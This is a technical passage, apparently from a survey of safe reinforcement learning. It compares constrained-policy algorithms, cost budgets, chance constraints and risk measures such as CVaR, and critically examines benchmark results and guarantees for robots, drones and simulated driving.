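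Instability is still a widely recognised difficulty, even for methods with a single multiplier, according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Several recent algorithms borrow from control engineering, where a thermostat that responds only to accumulated error also overshoots. PID Lagrangian methods adjust the multiplier using the current violation and its trend as well as past violations. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) presents a method that also estimates outside disturbances and compensates for them, and that includes the classic and PID updates as special cases.

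In theory, the Lagrangian method can converge to a policy that meets the budget. Achiam and colleagues emphasise that this guarantee covers only the policy at the end of training, so earlier policies may exceed the budget. For policies trained in simulation, this limitation matters less than the assumptions behind the proofs. One well-known convergence proof assumes, among other things, that every locally optimal policy meets the constraint, which is close to assuming the result. If cost is still oscillating around the budget when training ends, whether the final policy meets the budget depends partly on when the developer stops.

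### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimization (CPO) to keep every policy close to the budget during training as well. It works out a new multiplier from scratch at each update, so no old value lags behind. One update goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy and collect a batch of runs.
2. Estimate, for each action, how much more reward and how much more cost it leads to than the policy's average choice in that state.
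3. Look for the new policy with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within the budget and whose behaviour differs only slightly from the current policy's. The set of policies that are similar enough is called the trust region.
4. If no policy in the trust region meets the budget, ignore reward and reduce cost as much as possible. This is the recovery step.
5. Check the result against the estimates and shorten the step if it breaks a limit.

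The trust region is there because the estimates come from states that the current policy visits. A very different policy would visit other states, where the estimates might be wrong. Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how much this can matter. If an update solves step 3 exactly, the new policy satisfies

J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the size of the trust region and ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from choosing one action with the new policy instead of the old one.

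This guarantee is weak at common settings. With a discount factor of 0.99 and δ of 0.01, the extra term is about 1,400ε. If cost is at most 1 per step, no policy can have a discounted total above 100, so every policy satisfies the bound once ε exceeds about 0.07. The formula shows that small updates are safer than large ones, but it could not serve as evidence in an assurance case.

The practical version of CPO doesn't solve step 3 exactly either. It uses linear approximations of the reward and cost and a quadratic approximation of the difference in behaviour, all estimated from a finite batch. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that CPO can take a bad step as a result, which is why it needs the recovery step. They also create a safety margin by adding the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost. In their experiments with a point-like robot, the ant and a simple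 humanoid, CPO kept cost near the limit throughout training, whereas the Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot it.

### Results with a positive budget

In 2019, OpenAI researchers released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots have to reach goals or push objects without touching hazards. It became the standard test for CMDP algorithms, and its results already suggested that simple Lagrangian methods could match or beat more elaborate ones such as CPO. A group including researchers at Peking University has since maintained it as Safety-Gymnasium and added tasks in which a robot must stay below a speed limit. The usual budget is an average cost of 25 per run.

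*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compared 12 algorithms on nine of these tasks with that budget, training each five times. PPO-Lagrangian, a widely used Lagrangian method, ended with an average cost above 25 on four tasks. Three of those results were within the margin of error, but on the swimming robot's task the cost was 30.5. CPO ended above the budget on the hopping robot's task and on three of the four navigation tasks. Its highest average cost was 33.3, for a car-like robot that has to press buttons. C-TRPO, a later relative of CPO built so that its trust region contains only safe policies, reached 34.8 on the same task. In theory both algorithms should keep to the budget or very near it, so the approximations evidently matter.

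The new algorithm, CSPO, stayed below 25 on all nine tasks. It is a Lagrangian method that adds a correction only while cost is over budget. The correction is larger where cost responds less to changes in the policy, so the policy returns to the budget quickly without overshooting. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that a multiplier method met its average-cost budget in all six settings of HASARD, a benchmark built from first-person video-game scenes. Newer algorithms can therefore meet an average budget fairly reliably, at least in simulation.

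But meeting the budget is a weak safety requirement. A run in Safety-Gymnasium lasts 1,000 steps, and a robot can be in contact with a hazard for 25 of them, on average, and still count as safe. The algorithms use most of this budget. On the four navigation tasks, CSPO's average cost was between 23.4 and 24.4. This is optimal in a CMDP, because if a shorter route through a hazard earns more reward, the best policy takes it until the budget runs out.

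In driving simulations, policies with a lower average cost can still drive unacceptably. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, trained policies on 20 random road maps in the MetaDrive simulator and tested them on 20 new ones. A collision or lane departure had a cost of 1. PPO, a standard algorithm without a cost budget, reached the destination in 71% of drives with an average cost of 15.3. PPO-Lagrangian cut the cost to 2.6, but its success rate fell to 63%. TRPO-Lagrangian cut the cost to 1.6 but reached the destination in only 27% of drives.

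Hu and colleagues' method adds a check on the next few states and did better on both measures, with 91% success and a cost of 1.3. That is still more than one collision or lane departure per drive. The tests used small networks from 2024 in a deliberately difficult simulator, where accidents blocked many of the roads, so the results don't indicate what a commercial system could achieve. They do show that a sixfold drop in average cost can leave a policy that no regulator would consider. The average also hid large differences between situations. In a separate test, PPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 0.04 on an entry ramp and 1.82 in a sharp left turn.

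### Experiments with a budget of zero

If a budget of 25 is too generous, the obvious alternative is zero. Costs can't be negative, so a policy with an expected cost of zero violates its constraint with probability zero. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) tests ten existing algorithms with a zero budget on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using the hardest level of the navigation tasks. It trains each algorithm five times for 20 million steps and counts the runs with no violation. It also reports "safe reward", the average return when every run with a violation counts as 0.

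The table gives their results for two tasks in which a robot must reach a goal among hazards. "Point" is a simple robot that turns and moves forwards or backwards, and "Car" steers with two driven wheels.

| Algorithm | Point: runs without violation | Point: safe reward | Car: runs without violation | Car: safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 1.6 | 66% | 1.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 1.3 | 45% | 1.2 |
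| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 0.09 | 75% | 0.23 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.3 | 82% | −0.73 |
| C-TRPO | 88% | −2.2 | 89% | −1.9 |
| CUP | 15% | 0.95 | 15% | 0.93 |

No algorithm came near zero violations on these tasks. The safest, C-TRPO, still violated the constraint in more than one run in ten, and its negative reward means the robot tended to move away from the goal. In recordings of the car-like robot, CPO and C-TRPO avoided the area with the goal and the hazards. On the easier tasks, the new algorithm, SB-TRPO, completed 99% of runs without a violation when the car had to drive in a circle inside a boundary, and all runs when the hopping robot had to obey a speed limit.

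CPO's excessive caution comes from its recovery step. Suppose a car can stay on a side road or join a motorway, where a bad merge causes a crash. While the car still merges badly, the fastest way to cut its cost is to join the motorway less often. Wagner and colleagues prove, for a small example of this form, that CPO never again raises the probability of entering the risky state, even though a perfectly safe way through it exists. At each update, SB-TRPO requires only a fixed share of the largest cost reduction that the trust region allows (75% in the main experiments) and uses the remaining freedom to improve reward, which gives the car a chance to learn how to merge.

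For a problem with finitely many states and exact updates, Wagner and colleagues prove that SB-TRPO converges to the lowest achievable cost, and to the highest reward among policies with that cost. The practical version has to estimate everything from samples, and only 68% of its runs are free of violations, far short of what the theorem guarantees. They attribute the gap partly to noise in these estimates and partly to sparse cost signals, since a robot that narrowly misses a hazard receives no cost and learns nothing from the near miss. Sparse cost signals are a milder form of the problem that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues described, and they cause trouble even when a third of all runs contain a violation.

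A zero budget is particularly difficult for Lagrangian methods. Cost can never be below the budget, so the multiplier can only rise. If it starts too low, the policy stays unsafe for a long time, and if it rises too high, it cannot come back down.

Wagner and colleagues repeated some of the tests with a budget of 15. The share of CPO's runs without a violation fell from 99% to 0.1% for the swimming robot, and from 99% to 54% for the car driving in a circle. For the circling car, the larger budget raised CPO's safe reward from about 1 to 8.3 and C-TRPO's from 0.5 to 11, which contradicts the paper's claim that it brought no substantial gain in reward on these easier tasks. The larger budget led to useful behaviour from the car, but also to violations in a third to a half of its runs.

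### Isolated disasters within a budget

Tomashevskiy repeats the common objection that a policy can meet a limit on expected cost and still take isolated unsafe actions. For example, if 39 out of 40 runs have no cost and the last has a cost of 1,000, the average is 25, and the policy passes the standard benchmark. Tomashevskiy's experiments don't test this objection. They compare a policy trained without any budget to the same policy behind a filter, which reduced the average collision rate from 0.082 to 0.007. A policy trained with a strict budget might have had a collision rate anywhere between those two.

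A CMDP doesn't have to allow such disasters, because a designer can choose the cost and the budget differently. Suppose that a violation has a cost of 1, that the run then ends, and that the designer discounts nothing. The total cost of a run is then either 0 or 1, and

E[cost] = 1 × P(violation) + 0 × P(no violation) = P(violation)

In this set-up, a budget of 10⁻⁹ limits the probability that a run contains a violation to one in a billion, which is exactly a chance constraint. If runs continue after a violation, any run that contains one has a total cost of at least 1, so the probability of a violation can't exceed the expected cost. A budget of 0.001 therefore still keeps violations to at most one run in a thousand. A budget of 25 doesn't limit the probability at all, because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. Much of the objection is to the size of the budgets that benchmarks use.

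When cost is discounted, a budget on expected cost no longer caps the probability of a crash at the same value. With a cost of 1 per crash and a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that crashes at step 500 of every run has an expected cost of about 0.007. It therefore meets a budget of 0.01, which without discounting would limit crashes to 1% of runs. A designer who wants the budget to limit the probability of a crash has to leave cost undiscounted, even if the reward is discounted.

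A budget of zero avoids this problem, because any chance of a violation gives a positive expected cost, however small its weight. Wagner and colleagues argue that zero is the right choice for catastrophic harm, for which they see no meaningful "acceptable" amount. Aviation regulators do accept a very small amount, with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. A nonzero limit is reasonable because every policy that moves the vehicle in real traffic or weather may carry some risk, and a zero budget would then rule out all of them. Zero makes more sense as a training target, because it pushes the policy towards the lowest cost it can reach and doesn't let it accept violations in exchange for speed.

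A CMDP can express the tiny limit that aviation uses, but the standard algorithms have no practical way to learn a policy that meets it from violations alone. In the Lagrangian method, when violations have probability p, well above the budget, the multiplier rises by about ηp per update on average. By the argument about penalties, it has to reach about 1/p before it affects the policy much, which takes around 1/(ηp²) updates. Every tenfold drop in p therefore makes training a hundred times longer. With η at 0.01 and p at one in a million, training takes around 10¹⁴ updates. Starting with a very large multiplier avoids the wait but brings back the huge penalty and its noise.

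Even a correctly measured average can hide a failure in one part of the operating domain. If heavy rain makes up 1% of training runs, a policy that crashes in every heavy-rain run and no others has a violation probability of only 0.01. The designer could set a separate budget for heavy rain, but would have to know beforehand that heavy rain needs one.

Average budgets work well when people care about the average. For example, a fleet operator pays for total tyre wear and doesn't mind which trips caused it. Average budgets also suit comfort, if the aim is to keep harsh braking rare across many journeys. They suit energy use only in part, because they can limit the electricity bill but not the energy used on each trip. Wagner and colleagues give the example of a robot that must finish its mission before its battery runs out. If its average use equals the battery's capacity, the robot may run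 flat on half of its missions.

A single budget can't separate policy A, which has frequent scrapes, from policy B, which has rare fatal crashes. Both have an average harm of 0.01 per trip, so a budget of 0.01 accepts both, and any smaller budget rejects both. If the designer defines separate costs for scrapes and fatal crashes, a budget of 0.01 for the first and 10⁻⁷ for the second accepts A and rejects B. This is similar to how aviation rules treat severe failures. To apply the second budget, though, the training program has to detect a crash that happens once in a million trips.

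## Limits at every step and limits on the probability of any violation

A policy can stay within a limit on average cost even if most of the cost comes from a few moments or a few runs. Researchers have therefore proposed stricter limits. Some apply at every step, some restrict the share of runs that contain any violation, and some must hold in every run. These limits are much closer to what regulators ask for, but they are harder to learn to satisfy, and most algorithms train on an easier substitute.

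### Seven ways to write a limit

Wachi and colleagues collected seven common formulations. In the table, sₜ is the state at step t, cₜ is the cost at that step, and γ is the discount factor. E is an average over runs, and P is a probability over runs. "Almost surely" means "with probability one".

| Limit | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d | The average run stays within the budget |
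| Expected time in unsafe states | E[Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ unsafe)] ≤ d | The average run has few unsafe steps |
| Chance constraint | P(sₜ unsafe for some t) ≤ δ | At most a share δ of runs contains any unsafe step |
| Expected cost per step | E[cₜ] ≤ dₜ for every t | At each moment, the average over runs is low enough |
| Almost-sure total cost | P(Σ γᵗcₜ ≤ d) = 1 | Every run stays within the budget |
| Almost-sure cost per step, fixed limit | P(cₜ ≤ d) = 1 for every t | No step of any run exceeds the limit |
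| Almost-sure cost per step, changing limit | P(cₜ ≤ dₜ) = 1 for every t | The same, but the limit can vary over time |

A limit on the expected cost at each step still allows the cost to exceed that limit in some runs, because it constrains only the average over runs. Suppose the cost is the number of km/h by which a car exceeds the speed limit, and its expected value may be at most 1 at each step. A policy that obeys the speed limit in nine runs out of ten and drives 10 km/h too fast in the tenth meets this condition.

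A chance constraint limits the probability that a run contains any violation, so a run in which a car leaves its lane for a tenth of a second counts as much as one in which it leaves for a minute.

The almost-sure limit on total cost suits a robot that runs on a battery. A robot whose battery runs out on half of its missions can meet a limit on average energy use, but it violates the almost-sure limit. The almost-sure limits per step suit a drone that must never drop below a certain altitude, and the version with a changing limit can also handle a road where the speed limit varies.

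### Which limits imply which

Wachi and colleagues say that one problem can be transformed into another if both permit exactly the same policies. If the second problem permits only some of the first's policies, it is a conservative approximation. Solving it gives a policy that also meets the first problem's safety requirement but may be needlessly cautious.

Some transformations are simple. A limit on expected time in unsafe states is a limit on expected total cost, with a cost of 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others. A fixed limit per step is a special case of a limit that can vary between steps. An almost-sure limit on total cost becomes a limit per step if each step's limit is the remaining budget. The remaining budget depends on the costs so far in the run, so the policy has to keep track of it.

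The survey also claims that a limit on expected total cost can be converted into expected limits per step. The proof sets each step's limit to the expected remaining budget, which differs from policy to policy. The claim fails if the limits are fixed in advance. For example, in a run of two steps with no discounting and a budget of 1, a policy can meet the budget by incurring a cost of 1 at either step and none at the other. Step limits that permit both policies must allow a cost of 1 at each step, so they also permit a policy that incurs a total cost of 2.

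The chance constraint has a conservative approximation, which rests on the fact that the probability of at least one event is never larger than the sum of the events' probabilities:

P(unsafe at some step) ≤ P(unsafe at step 0) + … + P(unsafe at step T) = expected number of unsafe steps

This is why the budget of 0.001 in the previous section kept violations to at most one run in a thousand. The approximation can be very strict when a violation lasts many steps. If a car leaves its lane in one run out of 2,000 but stays out for 50 steps, it averages 0.025 unsafe steps per run. That is 25 times the budget, even though the car violates the lane limit at half the rate the chance constraint allows.

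Researchers accept this because the chance constraint itself is difficult to work with. It depends on the whole run and can't be split into a sum over steps as expected cost can. The survey's table of representative work has 22 papers on expected total cost and only four on chance constraints.

### How small risks per step add up

A violation probability means little without a duration. A controller that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. If each one has a one-in-a-million chance of a violation, independently of the others, the probability of at least one violation in an hour is

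1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)³⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.035

or about 3.5%. In the other direction, a limit of one in a billion per hour, the figure for catastrophic failures of large aircraft, leaves each decision with

10⁻⁹ / 36,000 ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁴

or about 3 in 10¹⁴.

Decisions in a real vehicle aren't independent, since a car that is skidding now will probably still be skidding a tenth of a second later. The sum in the previous formula still limits the hourly risk to 3.6%, because it doesn't assume independence. If violations come in bursts of 50 steps, the true figure is nearer 0.07%. So a risk per step gives a reliable upper limit for the hour, but that limit may be far too pessimistic.

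### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, aim at the almost-sure limit on total cost. Their motivating example is an aircraft landing, for which a success probability of 0.99 may not be enough. Their method gives the policy one more input, the remaining budget z. It starts at d and changes at every step:

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ) / γ

Without discounting, the remaining budget z is the original budget minus the amount already used. Suppose a robot may touch hazards for 25 steps per run and has already done so for 24, so z is 1. A standard CMDP policy doesn't receive z, so it acts as it would with all 25 steps left. A policy that receives z can take a shortcut through the hazards early in the run and a longer route around them later.

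The method also replaces the policy's normal reward with a large penalty n at every step once z falls below zero. If n were infinite, any chance of overspending would make the expected return infinitely bad, so the best policy would never overspend, if any policy can avoid it. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values for finite n approach those for infinite n as n grows, and that the policy needs only the current state and z to act optimally.

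Because all the changes are in the environment, any standard RL algorithm can train the policy. A developer can also vary the starting budget during training to get a single policy that works for a range of budgets.

But training can only use a finite penalty, which brings back the problem that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues described. A moderate penalty barely discourages the policy from exceeding the budget on very rare occasions, and a huge one makes training noisy. The method improves on budgets that apply only on average, because the policy can react to how much it has already used, but the "probability one" guarantee applies to the ideal problem, not to the trained policy.

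### A multiplier for each state

The Lagrangian method from the previous section uses one multiplier, so it applies the same penalty weight in every state. This works badly for limits at every step, because a multiplier large enough for a sharp bend makes the car drive too slowly on an empty straight. The natural solution is a separate multiplier for each state. Driving has infinitely many states, so researchers train a second neural network to output the multiplier.

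Such networks make the usual oscillation worse. A correction in one state also affects similar states that didn't need it. And once the policy has learned to avoid a hazard, it collects little new data there, so the network may stop assigning the hazard a high penalty.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* offers two remedies. It adds a penalty proportional to the square of the violation, which acts at once while the multiplier is still catching up. It also changes how the multiplier network learns. For each state, the program works out a target,

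target = max(0, λ + ρF)

where λ is the current multiplier, F is the expected future cost from that state, and ρ is the weight of the squared penalty. It then trains the network to match these targets, as in ordinary supervised learning.

On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five training runs each, the method had the best overall balance of return and cost among eight algorithms. In a task with obstacles, the multipliers rose around each obstacle as the robot went faster, which makes physical sense because a faster robot needs more room to brake.

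The theory guarantees an optimal policy that never violates the limit, but it assumes that the return is concave and the cost convex in the policy, which generally isn't true for neural networks. The experiments also relax the limit on F from 0 to 0.1 to avoid excessive caution, so a state with a one-in-ten chance of a brief violation at the next step can meet that limit.

### Bounds that hold with high probability

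Another approach is to limit the cost of the worst step in each run. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) expresses this highest cost as a sum, which standard methods can handle. The program records the highest cost so far in the run and counts against the policy only the amount by which a new cost exceeds it. If the costs are 2, 5, 3 and 7, the amounts counted are 2, 3, 0 and 2, which add up to the highest cost, 7.

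Limiting the mean of this worst cost would still allow rare, very bad runs, so the method limits the mean plus k times the variance. Whatever the shape of the distribution, the worst cost then stays below the limit with a probability of at least

1 − 1 / (k²ψ + 1)

where ψ is the smallest variance that the worst cost can have. With ψ = 1, k = 3 gives 90% and k = 10 gives 99%. The formula is useful at that level but not at the level of aviation. To guarantee one in a billion from the mean and variance alone, the standard deviation has to be about 1/31,600 of the distance between the mean and the limit. For a drone that stays a metre inside its limit on average, that is 0.03 mm. The program also has to estimate the mean and variance from samples, which adds error.

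*Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks the chance constraint more directly. The program simulates many runs, sorts them by how close each came to breaking the limit, and checks whether the run at the required percentile stayed within it. With 1,000 runs and a permitted violation rate of 5%, roughly the 950th run must be within the limit. This requires no assumption about the distribution, but a permitted rate of one in a million would require at least a million runs to have even one in the tail.

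*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* calculates the violation probability by working backwards. Like Sauté RL, it tracks the remaining budget b. At the end of a run, the violation probability q is 1 if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise. For earlier steps,

q(s, b, t) = Σ P(s′|s,a) · q(s′, b′, t+1)

where the sum runs over possible next states s′, and b′ is the budget left after action a. The transition probabilities come from samples, so the program uses the most pessimistic ones that are consistent with the data. The guarantee covers problems with finitely many states and assumes that a planner can solve the resulting optimisation problem.

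The paper tests the method on a simulated power grid with a battery, where the probability of excessive line overload may be at most 15%. With 1,500 samples for each state and action, the method found an acceptable policy in 59 of 60 trials, and with 5,000 it found the best one every time. A method that limited expected cost instead, strictly enough to imply the same 15% limit, found no acceptable policy with 10,000 samples or fewer. With perfect knowledge of the grid, this conservative approximation would lose only about 0.2% of the return, so its main drawback in this example is that it needs more data.

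A second algorithm in the paper works without a model of the environment and tests the finished policy on fresh runs. The number of runs grows with 1/ρ², where ρ is the safety margin below the permitted probability. For 95% confidence and a margin of 0.01, the paper's formula gives about 74,000 runs. If the permitted probability is 10⁻⁹, the margin can be at most 10⁻⁹, and the formula gives more than 7 × 10¹⁸ runs. Better statistical methods for rare events would require far fewer runs, but still billions.

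A high-probability guarantee can also cover how much harm occurs during learning. In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) add up every amount by which an action's mean harm exceeds the limit, so a step below the limit can't offset one above it. They prove that, with high probability, this total grows roughly with the square root of the number of runs. After a hundred times as many runs, the average excess per run is about ten times smaller. The learner still breaks the limit along the way, which would be acceptable in a simulator. The limit also applies to the average over each action's possible outcomes, so if a crash counts as 1 unit of harm and the limit is 0.01, an action with a 1% chance of a crash is allowed.

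### Trials on a humanoid robot and a drone

Researchers at Caltech have taken this kind of training to real robots. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes an algorithm that corrects each update of the policy:

1. Work out the update that PPO, the standard algorithm, would make.
2. Estimate from simulated runs how far the policy is from its safety limit and how changes to the network would affect that.
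3. Keep the PPO update if it passes a test designed to keep the policy within the limit, or to bring it back if it is already outside. Otherwise, use the closest update that passes.

The researchers trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl. While walking, it had to keep its base at least 0.67 m high and lean no more than about 20° sideways or 29° forwards or backwards. While crawling, it had to keep its base and head below 0.2 m. They also trained a Crazyflie, a very small drone, to stay at least 0.1 m from obstacles, some of which flew towards it. They allowed a 10% probability of any violation in a ten-second run for the humanoid and 5% for the drone.

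In simulation, the new policies violated their limits much less often than PPO policies trained for the same task and earned similar rewards. On the squatting task, they also had fewer violations than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. PPO with an added safety penalty did about as well on that task when the penalty had the right weight, but the best weight varied a lot between tasks. For the drone, larger penalties made PPO training unstable. The new policies worked on the real robots without further training, although the paper presents those trials as demonstrations and gives no violation rate.

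The algorithm can use a true chance constraint, but learning tended to stall when the researchers tried one, possibly because a single yes or no per run gives too little information. They trained on a cost per step instead. An unsafe step has a cost slightly below 1, and a safe step has a slightly negative cost. Without discounting, the total meets the constraint only if the expected number of unsafe steps is at most 0.1 (0.05 for the drone). This is the conservative approximation described above. A smoothed version of the cost also rewards the robot for keeping away from the limit.

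The experiments, however, used a discount factor of 0.99, and the paper proves how much discounting can weaken the guarantee. At 50 decisions per second for ten seconds, the proven limit on the humanoid's violation probability is about 3, and for the drone, at 100 decisions per second, it is about 115. Since no probability exceeds 1, the theorem guarantees nothing at these settings. The paper acknowledges that its guarantees are loose compared with the low violation rates measured in the experiments, and that the experiments don't meet some of its assumptions, such as the required number of simulated runs per update.

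The permitted rates are also far higher than a vehicle regulator would consider. An hour contains 360 ten-second periods, so a limit of 10% per period allows 36 periods with a violation, and 5% allows 18. Leaning too far is much less serious than a crash, though, and these were research robots in a laboratory.

### Probability one in the model and in the world

Every probability in this section refers to a model, usually the training simulator. The simulated cars in Tartu never drove on ice, so a policy that stayed in its lane with probability one in that simulator could still slide off a real icy road without contradicting the guarantee.

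The model also determines whether any policy can satisfy a limit with probability one. If simulated gusts follow a bell curve, which has no upper end, there is always some chance of a gust strong enough to push the drone below its altitude floor, so no policy can meet an almost-sure limit. Zhao and colleagues call strict limits at every step impractical for this reason. If a designer caps the simulated gusts at 15 m/s, a policy may be able to meet the limit, but the guarantee doesn't cover stronger gusts in real wind.

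Developers can make the model cover a wider range of conditions by varying it at random during training. The Caltech team varied friction, sensor errors and pushes on the body for the humanoid, and command delays and drag for the drone. This probably helped the policies work on real hardware, but it doesn't show that real conditions fall within the range the team chose.

The violation probability in a chance constraint also depends on how often the simulator produces each situation. The policy from the previous section that crashes only in heavy rain has a violation probability of 1% in the simulator, but it would have a violation probability of 5% in a city where heavy rain affects 5% of trips.

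### Frequency without severity

A chance constraint separates the two example policies, which an average budget could not do, but it accepts the wrong one. If any contact counts as a violation and the limit is one trip in 1,000, policy A fails because it scrapes something on one trip in 100, while policy B passes because it crashes, fatally, only once in a million trips. Giving deaths a higher cost does not change this result, because the constraint depends only on how many runs include a violation.

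Separate limits for scrapes and fatal crashes solve this problem, as they do for average budgets, but they require the designer to list the possible harms by severity beforehand.

An almost-sure limit on total harm takes severity into account without such a list. With a ceiling of 1 per trip, A passes, and B fails because its worst trip causes a harm of 10,000. But a policy that scraped something on every trip would also pass, because the ceiling doesn't restrict how often smaller harms occur.

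## Risk-sensitive objectives: giving more weight to bad outcomes

A chance constraint counts bad runs regardless of how bad they are, and under an average budget, many good runs can offset one terrible one. Risk-sensitive objectives combine frequency and severity in a single number that gives bad outcomes more weight than an average does. Training can minimise that number or keep it below a limit. With a suitable parameter value, the number can distinguish policy A, which has frequent scrapes, from policy B, which has rare fatal crashes, but researchers usually choose values suited to accidents far more common than B's.

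### Four measures of risk

Let Z be the total harm in a run. A variance penalty adds a multiple of the spread to the average:

E[Z] + β · Var[Z]

The variance is about 0.01 for policy A and about 100 for policy B, so with β = 1, B scores about 5,000 times worse on this measure. But variance counts deviations in both directions, so a run that goes much better than average raises it as much as one that goes worse by the same amount.

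Exponential utility makes the weight of an outcome grow exponentially with its harm:

(1/β) · log E[exp(βZ)]

For small β, this is roughly the average plus β/2 times the variance. For large β, it approaches the worst case. It takes the whole distribution into account, but Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) point out in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* that β is often hard to choose. Policy B's risk rises from 0.017 at β = 0.0001 to about 22 at β = 0.001 and about 8,600 at β = 0.01, while Policy A's stays at 0.01.

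Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, avoid this choice in one special case. Their algorithm scores each step by the logarithm of the probability that the next state is safe. The exponential of a sum of logarithms is a product, so the exponential criterion measures how fast the probability of having stayed safe shrinks over a long run. However, it treats all unsafe states alike, regardless of severity.

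Value at risk (VaR) is the level of harm that at most a chosen share α of runs exceed. A limit on VaR is equivalent to a chance constraint, so VaR also ignores how far harm goes beyond that level and can rate policy B as safer.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average harm over the worst share α of runs. It reflects how severe the worst outcomes are but does not depend on the harm in the other runs. Papers write the worst 5% as either 0.05 or 0.95. Here, α is always the share of worst runs, so the worst 5% is α = 0.05.

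### How rare the tail has to be

The worst 1% of a million trips is 10,000 trips. Under policy A, all of them are scrapes, with a total harm of 10,000. Under policy B, one is a fatal crash and the other 9,999 are harmless, which also gives a total of 10,000. Both policies therefore have a CVaR of 1, and the measure can't tell them apart. A smaller tail separates them:

| Worst share of trips | CVaR of policy A | CVaR of policy B |
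|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 100 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1 | 10,000 |

The first two rows follow a general rule. If harm occurs in at most a share α of runs, the worst share α contains all the harm, so CVaR equals E[Z]/α. A limit of 0.04 on mean harm in the worst 25% of runs is then equivalent to a limit of 0.01 on mean harm across all runs.

If the algorithm applies CVaR to the return, the rule changes a little, because slow or uncomfortable trips then fill the rest of the tail. A crash still gets at most 1/α times its ordinary weight, which is four times for the worst 25% (α = 0.25). By the earlier argument about penalties, that is far too little for an accident as rare as B's.

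The tail therefore has to be about as rare as the accident, and training hardly ever samples it. Suppose a program estimates CVaR over the worst 0.01% of trips in a batch of 10,000, so the tail is the single worst trip. For policy A, the estimate is almost always 1. For policy B, it is 10,000 in about 1% of batches and 0 in the rest. Policy B's estimates are about right on average, but it looks safer than policy A in about 99% of batches.

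### Axioms for measuring risk

In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) propose six properties that a sensible risk measure should have. They imagine an agency that certifies robots and asks each owner for a deposit to cover possible damage. All costs are expressed in money, and the risk is the size of the deposit.

| Property | Meaning for the deposit | Measures that lack it |
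|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A robot that costs at least as much in every situation needs at least as large a deposit | Variance penalty |
| Translation invariance | A certain extra cost adds exactly that amount | None of the four |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every cost doubles the deposit | Variance penalty, exponential utility |
| Subadditivity | Two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits | Variance penalty, exponential utility, VaR |
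| Comonotone additivity | If two costs always rise and fall together, combining them saves nothing | Variance penalty, exponential utility |
| Law invariance | Equal distributions of cost need equal deposits | None of the four |

The variance penalty is translation invariant, because adding a fixed cost leaves the variance unchanged, although Majumdar and Pavone say that it lacks this property too.

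In one of their examples, one controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 under the same four disturbances. The first never costs more than the second and sometimes costs less. With β = 1, though, the variance penalty gives the first a risk of 3.75 and the second a risk of 3.44, because the second's costs vary less. A robot that minimized this measure would therefore choose the second controller.

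CVaR satisfies all six axioms, which is one reason for its popularity, but so do expected cost and worst-case cost. Every measure that satisfies all six is a weighted mixture of CVaRs with different tail shares, so a designer who accepts the axioms must still choose the tail shares and their weights. The requirement that all costs be expressed in money is also hard to reconcile with aviation's separate limits for catastrophic failures.

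### Plans that stop being optimal midway

CVaR has another problem when decisions are made in sequence. Suppose a car finds its road closed on 10% of trips and has no delay on the others. When the road is closed, the car can take a short detour, which adds 10 minutes with 90% probability and 60 minutes with 10% probability, or a long detour, which always adds 20 minutes.

Before the trip, the worst 10% of possible trips are exactly those with a closed road. On those trips, the short detour has an average delay of 15 minutes and the long detour 20, so planning to take the short detour gives the lower CVaR. Once the car reaches the closed road, the worst 10% of the remaining outcomes on the short detour is the 60-minute delay. The long detour now has the lower CVaR, so the car switches to it, even though its plan already accounted for the closure and it has learned nothing else.

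This is the problem of time consistency. Majumdar and Pavone give an opposite example, in which a plan exceeds its CVaR limit at the start but meets it in every situation the car could be in one step later.

One remedy is to keep to the plan made at the start. Chow and colleagues note that an optimal policy for this purpose needs only the time, the current state and the cost so far. Sauté RL gave its policies similar information, the remaining budget. Keeping to the original plan suits a regulator who counts accidents over all of a fleet's trips, because it minimises CVaR over those trips.

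Majumdar and Pavone prefer to apply the risk measure again at every step:

risk = Z₀ + ρ(Z₁ + ρ(Z₂ + …))

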